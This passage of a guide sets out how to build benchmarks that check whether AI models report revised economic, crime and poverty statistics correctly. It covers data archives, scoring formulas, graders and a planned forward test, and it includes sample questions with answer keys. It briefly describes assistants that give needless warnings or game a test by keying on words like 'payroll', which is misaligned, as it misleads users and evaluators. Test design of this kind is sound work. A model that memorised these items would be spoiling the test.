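ALFRED is the obvious source, but its terms restrict use in AI development, which may include testing. The main alternative for the United States is the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. For other rich countries, the Dallas Fed's *Real-time historical dataset for the OECD* covers the years before the OECD's own revisions database begins, and the OECD's *Revisions analysis (Edition 2020)* (2020) is a snapshot of revisions data. The UK's statistical office publishes revision tables. The widest coverage comes from past editions of the IMF database described on the *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* questions page and of the World Bank's *World Development Indicators*.

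| Archive | Coverage | Vintages |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed | US output, income, jobs, prices and other economic series | From November 1965 |
| Dallas Fed | 13 economic variables in 26 countries | 1962 to 1998, quarterly |
| OECD | GDP, prices, jobs, trade and other economic series | From January 1999, monthly |
| ONS | UK series, especially GDP | GDP growth from 1961, others vary |
| IMF | Output, prices, public finances and forecasts by country | From April 1999, twice a year |
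| World Bank | About 1,600 development indicators for almost 220 economies | From 1989 |

Each archive has quirks that can make a test's answer key wrong. The Philadelphia Fed's main files hold levels, so a program has to calculate each growth rate from levels in the same vintage. A separate file gives the first, second and third published growth rates for selected series, which is simpler if three releases are enough. Archives can also contain mistakes. The Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* lists corrections, including the deletion of three wrong values for corporate profits.

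The Dallas Fed data come from printed issues of an OECD periodical, and each vintage takes the date of the issue. If the OECD collected a figure in early January 1991 and printed it in February, the vintage is February 1991. Test questions should therefore be about what the OECD had published by then, since the national office may have released the figure earlier. Most issues contained only the latest 8 to 10 quarters. Researchers usually fill in the older quarters by assuming that the growth rates in earlier vintages were correct. That is reasonable for fitting a model, but the OECD never published those values in that vintage, so they don't belong in an answer key.

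IMF editions mix outcomes with forecasts, but a test can separate them because the downloadable file gives the last year of actual data for each series. European Union totals make good test questions about coverage because the IMF recalculates them for past years using the current members. It has left out the United Kingdom since April 2020, so the EU's total GDP for 2015 can fall between editions even if no country revises anything. According to the IMF's *World Economic and Financial Surveys* (2020), the April 2020 edition includes only a few indicators, such as growth, consumer prices and unemployment, because of the uncertainty at the time. It leaves out government debt, so the right answer to a question about debt "as of April 2020" comes from an earlier edition.

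Few archives record why a figure changed. The World Bank's *2015* (2015), a blog post about building the bank's archive, shows that the 2014 edition considerably revised US GDP for 1980 to 2000 because the United States had adopted new accounting standards. But the bank could not trace the reason for every change across some 50 updates. At the time, it attached only the newest notes to the old data, so a program could have paired a 2002 figure with a 2014 definition. The ONS does better by labelling past versions of a series as scheduled revisions or corrections. These labels are still broad, because a scheduled revision can combine new data with new methods, as the ONS did for research and development in its 2025 annual accounts.

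### Health, crime and poverty

The archives above are mostly economic, so a test built only from them would show little about how assistants handle figures on disease, crime or poverty, which people also dispute.

Poverty is the best covered of these subjects. The World Bank's documentation for its poverty platform lists 12 versions of the data, two for each of six release dates between September 2022 and April 2025. The two versions in each release use different years' prices to compare countries, so a test can change the price basis while keeping the survey data fixed. The results also include fields on whether surveys are comparable, which helps with questions about breaks in the data. The World Bank's *PIP data updates* records the changes for each country and year.

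*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a health archive of more than 170 US series. Every value has the date of the event and the date on which CMU Delphi, the research group that runs the archive, issued it. The issue date can be later than the original publication, so the archive doesn't always show what the official source had released that day. It also mixes official counts with surveys, insurance claims and Google searches. Reinhart and colleagues built it partly because many sources keep no convenient public record of their revisions. The archive mainly covers COVID-19 in the United States, and Delphi has frozen several of its other data sources, including some on dengue and influenza.

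For US crime, a test maker can compare successive annual reports from the FBI. The FBI first reported that violent crime fell by 2.1 percent in 2022, but its 2024 data showed a 4.5 percent rise for that year. FactCheck.org's *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024) explains that the press release did not mention the change, so someone who had saved only press releases would have missed it. The FBI also planned to move to monthly releases with continuous updates, so anyone who wants to test assistants on those figures later should save the data files now.

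### Six types of question

The examples below assume that someone asks in December 2026.

| Type | Question | What a right answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | How many jobs did the United States add in 2025? | 116,000, with a mention of the large revision |
| Value as known on a date | What was the official figure on 20 February 2026? | 181,000 |
| Comparison across a break | The World Bank's count of extremely poor people for 2022 went from 713 million to 838 million. Did 125 million people become poor? | No, the bank raised its poverty line and added new data |
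| Two sources that disagree | Was US employment in October 2026 159.3 million or 163.6 million? | Both, because one counts jobs and the other counts people |
| False premise from an old figure | Why was US job growth in 2025 as high as 584,000? | A correction to 116,000 before any explanation |
| Control | What was the US unemployment rate in a month whose rate never changed? | The rate, without a warning |

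Figures that have never been revised can serve as controls to identify assistants that warn about everything, but some series have few of them. Agyekum and Obese found that 58 percent of monthly US unemployment rates since 2000 had been revised at least once, which leaves plenty of controls. For payrolls, the share was 99.7 percent, which leaves almost none. Unemployment controls should come from older months because the Bureau of Labor Statistics can still revise up to five years of seasonally adjusted rates.

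If every control is about unemployment and every revised figure is about payrolls, an assistant can pass by warning about revisions whenever the word "payroll" appears. The test also needs payroll questions whose answers no ordinary revision could change, such as whether the United States had more than 100 million payroll jobs in 2025.

Test results also depend on which periods the test covers. UK statisticians Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026) report in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy* that since 2000 the mean absolute revision to quarterly GDP growth has been 0.5 percentage points in recessions and recoveries and 0.2 points at other times. A test drawn mainly from 2020 and 2021 would therefore make UK figures look much less stable than they usually are. These revisions compare the first estimate with the one published three years later, when the ONS completes its normal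 cycle of data. The latest estimates for newer quarters may still change, so the answer key needs a date.

### Scoring a number

A program should first compare the answer with every published vintage. If the assistant gives the January figure when the question asks for the current one, it has retrieved a real but outdated number. If its answer matches no vintage, the program can calculate a blend score:

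blend = (a − first) / (latest − first),

where a is the answer. A score of 0 means the first estimate and 1 means the latest. In late February 2026, the first estimate of 2025 job growth was 584,000 and the latest was 181,000. An answer of 400,000 scores (400,000 − 584,000) / (181,000 − 584,000), or 0.46. It lies almost halfway between the two vintages and matches neither.

The comparison with every vintage has to come first because a revision history can contain more than two values. The latest figure has been 116,000 since March. An answer of 181,000, which is exactly what the bureau published in February, now scores 0.86 and could be mistaken for a blend.

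The formula also gives misleading scores when the revision is tiny. US growth in the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4 percent in the first estimate and −1.6 percent in the third. If an assistant had answered −2.0 that July, its blend score would have been 3, although the answer was only 0.4 percentage points from the latest figure. The test should calculate blend scores only for revisions well above rounding error, and report the plain error for the rest.

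A single blend score can't show that a model mixes vintages, because a random wrong number may also fall between two vintages. The Federal Reserve regression on blending used many quarters for this reason. Testers can plot the scores for several hundred figures. Peaks at 0 and 1 would suggest that the assistant recalls real figures but sometimes picks the wrong vintage, while a peak near the middle would suggest that it makes up figures between the two.

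Assistants may also give different answers to the same question. Crane and colleagues found that even the setting meant to control a model's randomness had almost no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers should therefore ask each question in several new conversations and score every answer separately.

### Scoring warnings

A test should count missed warnings and needless warnings separately. Suppose a revision matters in 100 questions and doesn't matter in another 100. An assistant that always warns and one that never warns would both score 100 out of 200 overall, even though the first gives 100 needless warnings and the second misses 100 necessary ones.

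To decide which questions need a warning, the test maker can compare the distance to the threshold with the average past revision, as described in the section on wording. But that average depends on the period. If the first estimate of UK growth is 0.6 percent and the question is whether growth exceeded 0.2 percent, the distance of 0.4 percentage points calls for a warning under the average for recessions and recoveries, but not under the average for normal times. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury count a recovery as complete once GDP has passed its earlier peak, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. The answer key should therefore use only the revision record available on the date of the question, and the test should report borderline cases separately.

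### Reading or remembering?

An assistant can get an old figure right by looking it up, recalling it from training data, or guessing well. *Reading or Remembering?* measured recall from training data by asking models questions that contained only a date.

The researchers' main question to each model was whether the first official estimate of US GDP growth in a given quarter was above or below 2 percent. They asked this for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024 and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "above 2 percent" to a randomly chosen quarter that was above 2 percent than to one that was below. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

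For comparison, the researchers put each question to a version of ChronoGPT whose training data ended before the outcome was public. They also tested some ChronoGPT versions with a fixed cutoff on all the questions, along with a simple rule that used only information from before the year in question.

| What answered | AUC |
|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, with a cutoff before each outcome | 0.48 |
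| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 0.64 |
| Seven ordinary open models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The version with the 2011 cutoff still scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about. Models can apparently do better than chance by exploiting patterns in dates and periods. An ordinary model's score is therefore evidence of memory only if it beats models that could not have known the answers to the same questions. Six of the seven ordinary models beat the ChronoGPT versions with early cutoffs, after a correction for making seven comparisons.

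The ordinary models seem to remember which years were strong. When the researchers compared quarters within the same year, these models scored only 0.53 to 0.62 after an adjustment for the wording of the dates, and none of the results was statistically significant. But few years contained both high and low quarters, so the study can't rule out that the models remember individual quarters. It also couldn't establish that the ordinary models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, remember more than the 1.55-billion-parameter ChronoGPT with the 2024 cutoff.

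A revision test needs baselines that show how well a model could score by guessing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised eleven of the twelve monthly job gains of 2025 downwards, so an assistant that always guessed "down" would be right about the direction 92 percent of the time. A test maker can estimate how much guessing helps by asking a model without search about revisions published after its training cutoff.

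A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training data contains. *Reading or Remembering?* searched the indexed training data of OLMo-2, an open model, and found no distinctive passages from Federal Reserve statements or minutes released after 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Test questions about the year before a model's cutoff may therefore cover information missing from its training data.

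Test makers can check more directly whether an assistant is reading or remembering by altering a document. They could give it a copy of the March 2026 jobs data in which December's loss is 27,000 instead of 17,000, which lowers the 2025 total from 116,000 to 106,000. An assistant that answers 106,000 has read the document, while one that answers 116,000 has probably relied on memory. An assistant that reports the document's figure and notes that it conflicts with what it remembers deserves full credit. The altered pages must stay inside the test so that no search engine finds them.

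### Many questions from one revision

A program could write hundreds of questions about the February 2026 payroll release, but an assistant that hasn't found the release will get most of them wrong for that one reason. The test should therefore treat all questions from one release as one cluster.

Correlation between results from the same release can greatly reduce a test's precision. Suppose a test has 600 questions, 20 from each of 30 releases, and results within a release have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of questions is 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 57. If an assistant gets 70 percent right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 4 points if all 600 questions were independent. Adding releases would reduce this margin much more than adding questions from the same releases.

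*Reading or Remembering?* examined whether models that may have seen later data made better use of Federal Reserve texts in GDP forecasts. It handled a similar problem by resampling whole years instead of individual quarters, which left only 25 units. With 50 quarters, its main test could reliably detect only reductions in error of at least about 9 to 13 percent, and every estimated benefit was below 4 percent. The results of a revision test should likewise include the smallest difference between assistants that the test could detect.

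### Graders and disputes

Most answers are sentences, so the grader has to extract the number from them. Crane and colleagues used a second model to do this. That is practical for thousands of answers, but such a model may pick the wrong number when an answer gives both the old and the new figure.

Grading errors matter most for the most accurate assistants. Suppose a grader rejects 5 percent of right answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. If an assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, its measured error rate will be 6.7 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the rejected answers will be right. People should therefore check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers.

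Some disputes have no agreed answer, so graders need a written rubric that states what a good answer includes. The test maker should write it before seeing any answers. The FBI's crime figures make a useful example. For the question "Did violent crime rise in 2022?", asked in late October 2024, a rubric could award one point for each of these:

- The latest data show a rise of 4.5 percent, after a first report of a 2.1 percent fall.
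- The comparison is weak because the 2021 figure rests on incomplete data. The FBI had changed its collection system, and even the revised figure used reports covering only 74 percent of the population.
- Violent crime in 2022 was still below its 2020 level.
- There is no evidence that the FBI manipulated the data.

An answer that gave only the newest percentage would earn partial credit. The crime analyst Jeff Asher told FactCheck.org that people should ignore the 2021 figure, so a rubric that gave full credit for the newest percentage alone would reward a poor answer.

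The same case provides a question with a false premise. A social media post claimed that the FBI had "found" 1,699 more murders in 2022. The FBI raised the 2022 count by 625 and lowered the 2021 count by 1,074, which together raised the change from 2021 to 2022 by 1,699. An assistant should correct the claim without denying that the FBI revised its counts.

At least two people should grade each disputed answer independently, without knowing which assistant wrote it. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague, and small differences between assistants' scores mean little.

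### A forward test in February 2027

The payroll benchmark due in February 2027 can be used as a test that no model can have memorised, because the final figures don't exist yet. The test maker should set the questions and scoring rules in advance but keep them private, since an assistant with search might otherwise find the answer key.

| Question | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
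| How many jobs did the United States add in 2025? | 116,000 | The new total |
| What was the official total for 2025 at the end of January 2027? | Not asked | 116,000 |
| How many retail jobs were there in March 2026? | The current figure | The new figure, probably lower |
| How many jobs did the United States add in 2015? | The published total | Probably the same total |

The question about January checks whether an assistant can still find the old figure when someone wants it. The 2015 question is a control, because new seasonal factors normally affect only the latest five years. The preliminary benchmark lowered retail employment by 154,600, so the retail question is useful in case the total for 2025 barely changes. All the questions should specify seasonally adjusted payroll jobs.

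The test maker would ask each question in 40 new conversations per assistant at every check. Checks could take place one week before the release, one day before it, and then an hour, a day, a week, a month and three months after it. Crane and colleagues found that their model's knowledge of release dates was least accurate around a release, with more premature answers just before it and more outdated ones just after. Their model worked from memory, and this schedule would show whether assistants with search have the same problem.

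The main result would be S(d), the share of answers that present the old figure as current d days after the release. An answer that gives the new total and mentions 116,000 as the earlier estimate should not count toward this share. The test maker could also report the first check at which S(d) falls below half. With 40 conversations, a share near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

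Some wrong answers are predictable enough to put in their own category. An assistant might subtract the whole preliminary revision of 79,000 from 116,000 and report 37,000, although only part of that revision belongs to 2025. It might also present the projection of about 57,000 as official. An assistant could make either mistake before or after the release.

Two comparisons would help to interpret the delay. A simple program that queries the bureau's database should switch to the new figure as soon as the database does. The same model without search should keep giving the old figure unless its developer updates it. The test maker should also save the pages each assistant opens. If an assistant opens the new release and still answers 116,000, it has misread the page or relied on its training data. If it opens only last year's articles, the error came from its search.

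Developers can replace the model behind a product without notice, so testers should record version numbers and, where possible, test a fixed version alongside the public product. The new seasonal adjustments to the household survey, due on 8 January 2027, would make a good rehearsal for the payroll test. That test would cover only one release, which search engines will probably pick up quickly because it is well known. Testers could use the annual updates to US and UK GDP next autumn to check whether assistants pick up revisions to less prominent figures, such as business investment or the saving ratio, as quickly.
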